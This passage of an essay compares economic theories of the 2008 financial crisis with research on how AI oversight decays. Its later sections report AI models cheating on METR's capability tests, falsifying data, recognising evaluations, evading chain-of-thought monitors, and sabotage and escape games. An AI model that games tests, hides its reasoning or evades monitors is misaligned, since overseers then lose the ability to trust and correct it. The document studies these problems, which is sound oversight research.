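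The figures partly support the view that the optimists of 2005 were unlucky rather than blind. Even at 40%, a crisis was less likely than not. An event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty, so a single crisis can't prove that the odds were wrong. If one forecaster had said 5% and another 40%, and both had seemed equally credible, the crisis would raise the probability that the second was right from 50% to 89%, which is a large shift but not proof. The 89% is also too generous to the second forecaster, because the 40% comes from data that include the 2008 crisis, so nobody could have calculated it in 2005.

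The optimists' own odds of a meltdown were high enough to justify more caution than banks or supervisors showed, so bad luck is a better excuse for their forecasts than for the lack of preparation. American rules required a bank to hold only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of triple-A mortgage securities. If a meltdown would halve the value of a CDO's top slice, then at Lehman's odds of one in twenty the expected loss would be $2.50 per $100, which is more than the capital the bank had to hold against it.

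## Theories of how slow decay can be discovered suddenly

House prices had been falling for about a year when, in August 2007, buyers of SIV debt began refusing to renew it. Anyone could follow the slow fall in published figures, but lenders changed their minds almost all at once. Economists and computer scientists have offered several explanations for this kind of sudden change. Four of them differ on when people lose their understanding and what makes them notice, so the events of 1998 to 2008 give some basis for choosing between them.

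### Skills that lapse while nothing goes wrong

Rajan gave the example of forensic accountants, who search company accounts for fraud and error. When investors distrust all accounts, every financial firm employs plenty of them to tell good companies from bad. As trust grows, firms let them go. When scandals then break, the firms can no longer judge which companies to believe.

He thought a market that has proved reliable attracts investors who know little, depend on public information and panic when that information looks doubtful. At the same time, skilled investors put less effort into finding things out for themselves, partly because prices follow the public information that everyone else is watching. As a result, fewer investors are able to step in during a crisis, even though more people depend on them to do so.

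Each cut can look sensible. Suppose a team of accountants costs $2 million a year and saves the firm $30 million whenever a scandal breaks. If that happens one year in ten, the team is worth $3 million a year. After ten quiet years, a manager might lower the estimate to one year in twenty, which makes the team worth $1.5 million a year, less than it costs. But there is a 35% chance of ten quiet years in a row even if the true rate is still one in ten. The manager also can't see how many scandals never happened because companies knew someone was checking.

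Under this theory, skills decline for as long as good times last, and people notice the loss at the first event that requires the missing skill. A supervisor could measure the decline earlier by counting specialists, or by testing which staff can find a known flaw in a set of accounts. The theory would be doubtful if firms that had kept their specialists did no better in a crisis than firms that had dismissed them.

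This theory fits the bank examiners well, since they read fewer loan files each year while bank failures were rare. Rajan also cited a 2002 study by Donald Morgan, who found that the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's had disagreed much more often about banks' bonds since 1986, and more often about banks than about other industries. One would expect this if outsiders were slowly losing their understanding of banks, but also if banks had become harder to understand while outsiders' skills stayed the same.

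The theory fits the years after 2001 badly. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom should have brought the forensic accountants back just before the subprime boom, yet lenders went on to check mortgage borrowers less. The theory holds only if skills are narrow, so that a scandal in company accounts revives only the checking of company accounts. It also explains little about CDOs made from subprime securities, which were so new that hardly anyone had been good at valuing them.

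Rajan himself stated the main objection. He thought that loan officers who stop visiting borrowers lose some judgement of their character, but that the volume and timeliness of credit records and accounting data might more than make up for it. This is persuasive where the data are sound, but less so for loans made without proof of income, because the borrower or broker could invent the income entered into the lender's computer.

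### Debt that nobody has reason to inspect

In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020), Dang, Gorton and Holmström explained how lenders can be ignorant without having lost any skill. A lender who suspects that the other side knows more will fear a bad deal and may refuse to trade. Trade is easiest when neither side has private information or a reason to seek it. This is why short-term debt works as a kind of money, and its usefulness depends on people not asking questions about it.

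An invented example shows when they start asking. A lender can pay 80 for a claim that promises 82. The collateral behind the claim is worth its average value plus 10 or minus 10, with equal odds, and for 0.5 the lender can find out which. Finding out helps only if the collateral turns out to be worth less than 80, because the lender can then keep the money. Inspection is therefore worth half of any shortfall below 80:

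| Average value of the collateral | Value if it turns out badly | What inspection is worth | Does the lender inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0 | No |
| 95 | 85 | 0 | No |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | No |
| 89.5 | 79.5 | 0.25 | No |
| 89 | 79 | 0.50 | No, it only breaks even |
| 88.9 | 78.9 | 0.55 | Yes |

If the average is *A*, the lender inspects when (90 − *A*)/2 is more than 0.5, so when *A* is below 89. Nobody inspects while the average falls from 100 to 89, and every lender inspects once it drops below 89. A supervisor who judged the market by how lenders behaved would have seen no change during the first 11 points of the decline.

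If the lender instead pays 80 for a four-fifths share of the same collateral, whose average value is 100, the share will be worth either 72 or 88. Inspection is then worth 4, eight times its cost, so the lender inspects from the start. Dang and colleagues proved that, for a given price and expected payment, debt gives the buyer less reason to inspect than any other claim. Debt backed by other debt gives even less reason, and most of banking, including SIVs, is built this way.

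Once lenders want to inspect, the borrower can keep asking for 80, and half of the lenders will find bad collateral and refuse. Or it can ask for less, so that inspecting is no longer worth the cost. Asking for less costs the borrower little in the example above, because the bad outcome is only 10 below the average, but it can be ruinous if the bad outcome is much worse. In a numerical example by Dang and colleagues, a bank needs to raise 0.30 and holds debt that is still worth 0.40 on average after terrible news, but could turn out to be worth nothing. The bank can raise only 0.04 without provoking an inspection. It is solvent, and an examiner who compared its assets with its debts would have passed it.

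Making inspection cheaper has little effect in the first example. If it cost 0.1 instead of 0.5, lenders would start inspecting when the average fell to 89.8 instead of 89, because there is no shortfall to find until the average falls to 90. The cushion between the loan and the collateral's value in the bad outcome is more useful to watch, since it shrinks from 10 to nothing while no lender has a reason to look at it.

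Gary Gorton, one of the three economists, also wrote a paper with Guillermo Ordoñez on how such ignorance builds up. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012), describes fragility growing "as information about counterparties decays". Suppose lenders have inspected 100 properties, and each year a fifth of them change in ways that only a new inspection would reveal. After three years the old reports are still accurate for about 51 properties, and after ten years for about 11. Owners of poor properties can now borrow as easily as owners of good ones, so credit booms until a small shock makes lenders want to know which properties are good.

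In this version the decay sets in gradually but is recognized suddenly. Gorton and Ordoñez also concluded that a planner acting for society would produce more information than private lenders do, though it would not always want to remove the fragility completely. This gives supervisors a clear job, which is to inspect during the years when lenders don't find it profitable. But Dang and colleagues showed that publishing imperfect information can itself set off the private inspections that stop trade, so an examiner would have to keep its findings quiet or be ready for the consequences.

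Gorton applied these ideas to 2007, which he saw as a bank run by financial firms on one another. Many firms financed their securities with repo, very short-term loans secured on those securities. He and Andrew Metrick estimated that the average haircut, the percentage by which such a loan falls short of the collateral's value, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008 for a range of riskier securities. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov later found that money market funds had made few repo loans against such securities, and that short-term debt issued by SIVs and similar vehicles contracted much more than those loans did. Their finding places the run in a different market but is consistent with Gorton's mechanism, because that debt was also backed by debt.

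In their review of the evidence, *The Information View of Financial Crises*, Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020) named three things to look for. Lenders should respond to bad news mainly by lending less or demanding more collateral, rather than by charging higher interest. Some short-term debt should become worth investigating in a crisis. Money markets should be opaque, sometimes on purpose. If lenders had raised their interest rates in step with falling house prices, the theory would be wrong.

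The theory fits 2007 fairly well. Buyers of SIV debt refused to renew it, and the price of insuring the lowest subprime slices moved about six months before the price of insuring the highest, which had thicker cushions. It fits September 2008 less well, because the overnight dollar rate in London jumped, so some lenders were still willing to lend at a higher rate. It also does little to explain 2001–03, when many companies defaulted and no run followed. In hindsight, one can say the cushions must have been thick enough, but predicting this would have required knowing how badly borrowers needed cash and how much inspection cost, and Dang and colleagues concede that regulators usually don't know either.

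The most serious objection is that the lenders in this theory make no mistakes. They know from the start that the collateral may turn out to be bad, and they accept the claim at a price that reflects that risk. The behaviour of many buyers of triple-A mortgage securities in 2006 suggests that they saw almost no risk.

### Outcomes that do not come to mind

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, made that objection and built a theory on it. They argued that a model with fully rational investors cannot explain "false substitutes", securities that people believe are riskless but that turn out to be risky. They instead assumed that people overlook some of what might happen. In their model, people consider only the two most likely of three possible outcomes, and news can change which two those are.

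This example follows the steps of the model with invented numbers. A project pays 120 if the economy grows, 90 in a downturn and 60 in a recession. Then some mildly bad news arrives. People hear this kind of news 45% of the time before growth, 56% before a downturn and 70% before a recession.

| Outcome | True chance before the news | Chance in investors' minds | True chance after the news | Chance in investors' minds |
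|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (pays 120) | 80% | 88% | 74% | 85% |
| Downturn (pays 90) | 11% | 12% | 13% | not considered |
| Recession (pays 60) | 9% | not considered | 13% | 15% |

The true chance of a recession has risen by four percentage points, but investors' estimate of it has risen from zero to 15%. This is because investors consider only the two most likely outcomes, and recession has just overtaken downturn as the second most likely.

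Before the news, bankers can sell claims on the project that promise 90 in total, and everyone regards them as perfectly safe. If anyone had been thinking of a recession, the bankers could have sold only 60 as safe. After the news, investors who want complete safety value the claims at 60, which is what they pay in a recession, although on the true odds they are still worth about 86. The bankers would buy them back for somewhat less than 86, but if they lack the cash, the price falls toward 60. This can happen even if nobody borrowed to buy the claims, because the cause is that bankers sold too many of them. A supervisor who watched only firms' borrowing could miss the problem.

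In this theory, people overlook the bad outcome from the start rather than losing an understanding they once had. The harm grows as bankers sell more financial claims that depend on people overlooking it. A small piece of news can make people suddenly recognize the risk, and sellers are as surprised as buyers.

Gennaioli and colleagues pointed to earlier cases of the same pattern. In the 1980s investment banks created mortgage securities meant to replace government bonds. They designed some so that early repayment by homeowners would barely affect them, judging by how homeowners had behaved in the past. In the early 1990s the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply and homeowners refinanced in unprecedented numbers. Prices fell even for the best-protected securities, and investors went back to government bonds. In September 2008 a money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer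 repay investors in full, and investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds.

These cases show that the pattern can recur, but they were chosen because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the new securities whose overlooked risks never materialised. The 2008 case is also awkward, because several money market funds had come close to the same loss in 1994. That episode should have alerted people to the danger, but by 2008 they had evidently forgotten it. The Federal Reserve's committee forgot Long-Term Capital Management in much the same way.

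A document written before the crisis that listed the outcome and gave it a probability would count against the theory. Lehman's 2005 forecast came close. Its table gave a meltdown a 5% chance, but its text never discussed one, which suggests the analysts gave it little thought. Gennaioli and colleagues accept that investors knew house prices could fall. They argue that investors were surprised by how fast prices fell and how strongly the top slices of CDOs reacted. This narrower claim fits the analysts' reports better.

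Rajan offers the main rival explanation, that managers take such risks knowingly because of how they are paid. Gennaioli and colleagues call his analysis prescient but emphasise neglect over incentives. Some managers in mortgage securitisation bought bigger houses for themselves in 2005, which is evidence for neglect, at least about house prices. Both explanations can be true, since people who are well paid to ignore a risk have little reason to keep it in mind.

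### Products that nobody can check

The other three theories assume that someone who wanted to know could have found out. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), by the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier, questions this assumption. The paper starts from the idea that some things are easy to make and very hard to take apart. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977. Recovering the two numbers from the answer is much more work, and with numbers hundreds of digits long no existing computer could do it in any reasonable time.

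In one model, a bank holds many kinds of loan and knows that some kinds, the lemons, are worthless. Buyers know that lemons exist but not which kinds they are. The bank makes many CDOs, each from a pool of different kinds of loan, and everyone can see what is in each pool. A CDO pays in full unless far more loans default than expected.

Suppose each pool has 100 loans, an ordinary loan defaults half the time, and the CDO pays unless more than 65 default. If 5% of all loans are lemons and the bank mixes them at random, a typical pool has about five, and its CDO fails less than 1% of the time. If the bank instead puts 20 lemons into some of the pools, those CDOs fail about 11% of the time. The bank needs to tamper with only some of its pools, and it moves only a few loans in each.

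A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch this by checking every possible set of loan types to see whether any turns up too often in the same group of CDOs. A pattern this strong would almost never arise by chance. But with 1,000 loan types, of which 50 are lemons, there are about 10^85 sets to check. Computer scientists believe no shortcut exists, so a real buyer cannot tell a rigged set of CDOs from an honest one. The problem is worse for CDOs made from other CDOs. In the most extreme version of the model, a buyer with unlimited computing power loses practically nothing to lemons, while a real buyer can lose the maximum.

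If the theory is right, neither more data nor a correct model would solve supervisors' problem, because the buyer in the theory already has both. Supervisors would have failed to understand the product from the day it was introduced, and they might never recognize this. Losses reveal that the CDOs were worse than expected, but in some versions of the model buyers cannot prove even then that the seller rigged them. Arora and colleagues describe this result as somewhat dependent on the model.

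The theory rests on an unproven conjecture about a computer science problem, and it would fail if someone found a fast way to spot the rigged pools. Its designers admit that improved methods would weaken their results. They also showed that sellers could design products that resist tampering, at least in the simple setting they studied. In ordinary CDOs, where excess defaults reduce the payment instead of cancelling it, the seller gains less from rigging. The theory is hard to test on past data because the derivatives market kept no public record of who traded what.

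The main competing account is simpler. Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford showed in 2009 that small errors in estimating the underlying risks lead to large errors in pricing a CDO. If so, honest sellers and buyers could both have been badly wrong. Arora and colleagues assumed there were no such errors to see whether a problem would remain. Their paper also cites earlier research in which sophisticated investment banks' valuations of the same product differed by as much as 17%, which suggests that the banks used different models, not one correct model that was too slow to run.

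Errors fit the events of 2007 and 2008 better than rigging does. A bank that rigs its CDOs should profit at its customers' expense, but Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch made CDOs and themselves lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgages. The rigging theory also leaves out house prices, which the losses tracked, and does not explain why people recognised the problem in August 2007.

The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes the one well-known case of alleged rigging. In 2010 the SEC accused Goldman Sachs of hiding that John Paulson, who was betting against a CDO, had helped choose what went into it. Two European banks lost almost $1 billion. One sentence of disclosure would have revealed Paulson's role without any computation.

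The theory is more useful for showing the limits of supervision. Before 2008, supervisors could have asked whether anyone could check a CDO made from other CDOs and, if no one could, treated that as a reason to restrict how much of it a bank could hold.

### The four mechanisms in one example

The example of the lender who pays 80 can show how the mechanisms interact. Suppose the borrower can raise the promised repayment whenever the lender needs a better return. Then only a change in what the lender knows, or collateral that is worth too little, can interrupt the loans.

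| What is different | The lender stops accepting the claim without question when the average falls below |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the swing is 10 and inspection costs 0.5 | 89 |
| Skills have lapsed, and inspection now costs 1.5 | 87 |
| The lender had in mind a swing of 10, and news is a reminder that it can be 25 | 104 |
| Nobody can inspect at any price | 80, at which point the lender refuses altogether |

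If lenders have lost the skill to inspect collateral, they go longer without inspecting it, and when they do, they find that it would be worth 3 less than the loan in a bad outcome, instead of 1 less. If inspection is impossible, the market stays quiet until the collateral's average value falls below the loan. An outsider watching the trading would see a stable market in both cases.

If the lender was neglecting a risk, it should have been inspecting all along at an average collateral value of 100, because a swing of 25 could leave the collateral worth only 75. The lender can change course without the collateral losing any value, so a supervisor who followed its average value would have had no warning.

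August 2007 has features of more than one row. American house prices had fallen only modestly by then, too little on their own to threaten most triple-A slices, so the sudden doubts about those slices look like investors thinking of outcomes they had neglected. Buyers of SIV debt look more like the lender in the first row, who did not need to know what the collateral was until it might not cover the loan. They then mostly refused to lend rather than find out which vehicles held bad securities, which suggests that checking would have cost them much more than 0.5.

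The examiners are the only group whose decline clearly fits the lapsed-skills explanation. They were also the only group whose job was to inspect even when inspection wasn't profitable. By 2007 they relied largely on the banks' own models, so anything the banks had failed to consider was probably missing from the examiners' reports too.

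## What tests of AI oversight show about gradual or sudden decline

Nobody tested bank examiners against a known answer before 2008, so historians have to use minutes, internal reviews and prices to infer how much the examiners understood. Researchers who study AI oversight can run such a test by pairing a weak overseer with a strong model, instructing the model to misbehave, and counting how often the overseer notices. Developers and outside testers have also begun to measure how well they can follow what the models already in use are doing.

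### What overseers of AI models can lose

Raters score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give more of the answers they prefer. Evaluators test it before release. Monitors, which are now often other AI models, check what it does in use.

A rater has lost understanding when they give the same score to a good answer and one that only looks good, an evaluator when test scores no longer reflect what the model can do or would do, and a monitor when the records of harmful and harmless behaviour look alike. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

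*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do AI research, separates the capacity to oversee such work from the oversight that takes place. A company can have the staff and tools and still skip the checks to save money. The paper focuses mainly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. This gap can widen while the overseers' skills stay the same, much as the market in CDOs outgrew what officials knew about it.

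### Experiments with a weak overseer and a strong opponent

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker models. The strong models usually did better than the weaker ones, though not as well as strong models trained on correct labels. The experiment did not include deceptive models, so it could not show whether a weak supervisor would notice misbehaviour.

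*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) added an opponent to tests of scalable oversight, its term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. In its games, a Guard tries to prevent some kind of misbehaviour and a Houdini tries to get away with it. Language models of differing ability played both roles against one another, and each received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini.

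The ratings use the Elo formula from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

| Houdini's lead in points | 10^(lead/400) | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 | 9% |
| 800 | 100 | 1% |

Each 400 points the Houdini gains on the Guard multiplies the odds against the Guard by ten. If the Houdini gained 20 points a month on an equally matched Guard, the Guard's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 39% after four months and 24% after ten. Anyone who ran the games regularly would see the decline coming.

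But the formula always gives a smooth curve, so the curve is not evidence that real oversight declines smoothly. Whether the decline is gradual or sudden depends more on how a model's rating in the game changes as its general ability grows. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people voting on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the game rating to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once the model had mastered the game.

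They checked this on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The results roughly followed the three phases, with some deviations among the weaker models.

The first flat phase can hide a coming decline. In an invented example, a Houdini's game rating stays flat until its general rating passes 1,200, then rises two points for each further point of general rating. The Guard doesn't change, and its game rating starts 300 points above the Houdini's.

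| Houdini's general rating | Houdini's lead in the game | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −300 | 85% |
| 1,200 | −300 | 85% |
| 1,300 | −100 | 64% |
| 1,400 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,500 | 300 | 15% |

A supervisor who tested the Guard when the Houdini's general ability was 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 would get the same reassuring result three times. Over the next 300 points the Guard's success collapses, even though the Houdini's ability keeps rising at the same steady pace. The top slice of a CDO behaves in much the same way.

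The researchers then studied four games closer to real oversight. The last column gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability, rather than in the game itself.

| Game | The Guard's job | As models became more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the secret enemy among them | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
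| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after two models argue | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find sabotage hidden in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, even though Debate looks by far the safest of the four games. More encouragingly, Guards improved faster than Houdinis in three of the four. If that held in practice, oversight would get easier as both sides advanced together, and the danger would be letting the overseer fall behind.

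The success rates are based on a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every check has to succeed. If the two roles are equally hard and improve at the same rate, checking a model 400 points ahead in one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% × 24%, or about 6%, of the time. If the Guard has a 400-point head start, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%. Chains therefore help only when the overseer already has the easier job.

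Engels and colleagues also considered a case in which oversight doesn't decline, and each round has the same chance *p* of failing for good. The chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 10% risk per round and a round every six months, there is an even chance of losing control within about three years and four months. Until that happens, the overseer has a perfect record, like Rajan's fund manager before the first default.

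The experiments have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They told models to act as villains, and a model pretending to escape may not act like one that wants to. The planted sabotage was often obvious to humans. The researchers also assumed that game ratings rise in a straight line between the flat phases, so they could not have found an abrupt drop in that range unless the data had been far from a line. The results support the claim that oversight gets harder as the gap widens, and they give rough odds for simple cases, but they are weak evidence about whether a real laboratory would lose oversight gradually.

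### A monitor that could have seen but did not look

A later experiment, *The Oversight Gap* (2026), found a failure that general ability did not explain. It tested nine language models as monitors and varied how much evidence the records contained, from none to enough for a perfect monitor to be right every time. With no evidence, all nine did no better than chance, which was the best anyone could do. With full evidence, they were right only 60.9% of the time on average and the best reached 70%, although a 20-line program could have got every case right.

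More capable models did not do detectably better, but nine models were too few to detect anything except a strong connection. Telling the models what to compare raised their scores to 99.7% and 100% in some tests. About 16 points of the original shortfall remained unexplained.

This seems at odds with Engels and colleagues, whose Guards generally improved with ability. But the overseers had different tasks in the two experiments. A judge in a debate knows the question, whereas the nine monitors had to work out for themselves which comparison would give the answer. Bank supervisors were in the monitors' position when they held several banks' valuations of similar securities and had no routine for acting on the differences. The monitors had not lost an understanding they once had, and replacing them with a more capable model might not have fixed the problem.

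### METR's three answers for one model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods to get a better score. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

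| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, so the test no longer measured what it was designed to measure.

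METR noticed the cheating because it routinely looks for it. A tester who recorded only whether the model's answers passed would have published a very high figure with no sign that anything was wrong. METR still had to judge the model, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Bank examiners had similarly relied on the banks' own figures, but METR, unlike many of them, said so at once.

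### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the model recognises it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly. The models misbehaved much less afterwards, but they also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

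The problem had grown a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with its new flagship model that September, includes a three-day evaluation by Apollo. Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest effort setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo nevertheless said that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

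Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) described an OpenAI study from November in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, so the test made them look less safe than they were in the real cases.

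The explanation seems to be that models misjudged what the test was for. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The match between test cases and real ones was only approximate. Even so, the study shows that evaluators can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by lowering every score.

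OpenAI also said that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial set-ups, so a test that seemed realistic to one may not seem realistic to the next. An evaluator who keeps using an old test could therefore go on getting precise scores that mean less each time. Researchers who were looking for these effects found them mostly by reading what the models wrote while reasoning, so this method works only as long as models put such thoughts in writing.

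### Written reasoning as a source of evidence

Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text to detect misbehaviour. It can reveal why a model did something, which its actions alone may not.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. To track it, OpenAI then proposed a way to score how much a monitor can infer from a model's reasoning, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the resulting 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. OpenAI also promised to publish the results for each new frontier reasoning model as long as the method mattered to its safety strategy.

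Early results were good. OpenAI wrote earlier in 2026 that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It was concerned that models might be able to deliberately change how they write their reasoning, so it gave them instructions about the text, such as using only lower-case letters, and counted how often they complied. The Decoder, in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reported success rates of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 and noted that stronger reasoning did not seem to bring more control.

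That reassurance was out of date within months. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's. The system card gives these success rates for reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and the odds are the number of successes per failure.

| Model | Success rate | Odds | Increase in the odds |
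|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 0.017 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 | 11 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 | 8 times |

Most of the change in percentage points came suddenly with Astra, but the two steps were about equal in odds. They were roughly 420 and 360 points on the Elo scale, where 400 points is a tenfold change in the odds. Three readings can't establish a trend, and the earlier figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are not comparable because those tests used much longer texts. But the example shows how a steady change can look like no change while the percentages are tiny, and then like a jump.

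A model that can control its reasoning might not use that ability to hide anything, so OpenAI also tested what monitors could infer when nobody had asked the model to conceal information. Monitors could infer less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote at length.

Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, so a supervisor who relied on them would have recorded an improvement in the same month that OpenAI announced a decline. OpenAI could announce the decline because it had already built the tests and committed to publishing the results. This is the clearest case of people noticing a decline because they had planned to look for one.

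Astra can also do more reasoning than earlier models without writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported UK AISI's finding that Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. For tasks within Astra's range, a monitor may be missing data because there is no written reasoning to read. In tests where researchers instructed models to evade monitors, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones.

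OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scaled them up. The paper measured how well models reason without written text and how well they control the text, as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. It traced gains in the first ability partly to better basic training and gains in the second partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Both are common ways of improving models.

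Giving a monitor more reasoning to read does not always help it catch violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), UK AISI used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules of a simulated task. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation. AISI pointed to the risk that models from one family share blind spots, which would make them poor checks on each other. A persuasive but wrong justification might also mislead a monitor, as it can a human reader.

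### How far the decline has gone

UK AISI has followed these changes from outside the companies. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people might lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. The institute then used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", even though the researchers had expected the decline and were watching for it.

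People who agree that oversight is getting worse disagree about how well it works. Jordan Taylor, who worked on both AISI reports, wrote in a personal note on the first that current oversight was "pretty decent", because people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad. He added that overseers might be playing "on easy-mode". The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* gave very high odds that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring would no longer do the job OpenAI asks of it. This is one person's forecast, but OpenAI also warned that a similar decline in future generations would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors.

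Counts of detected misbehaviour can't settle the disagreement. Suppose a model attempts 100 forbidden actions and the monitor catches 50. Its successor also attempts 100, but is 400 Elo points harder to catch, so the monitor catches 9. Detected misbehaviour has fallen by 82%, though the number of attempts hasn't changed. Researchers know the true number of attempts in their experiments because they arranged them, but the operator of a deployed model doesn't know how many it makes.

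In its June report, METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect problems. It said it might worry more if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Sol and the next flagship, Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That would be a steep drop for a monitor that also sees the models' actions, so Astra probably did behave better on these tasks. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability on different tasks.

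### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests concern AI monitors, and researchers know much less about the people who are supposed to supervise those monitors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, and no research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that AI systems now produce. Safety tests also tend to be short. In Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the AI developer Anthropic argues that single questions may not reveal how a model behaves over a long conversation.

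*What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of how human review might decay, by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. The researchers applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to what three AI companies had published about their own practices. In their account, reviewers read an AI agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to accept the explanation. As the agent's code and tests accumulate, reviewers come to use them as the standard for what is normal. Staff grant exceptions one at a time and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything.

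Removing a rule because it has gone unused is like dismissing Rajan's forensic accountants after ten quiet years. The analysis identifies plausible ways a gradual loss could happen, but does not measure whether it has happened at any company. A company could find out by planting known faults in the code and recording how many its reviewers caught each month. Without such a test, people would probably learn of the loss by accident.

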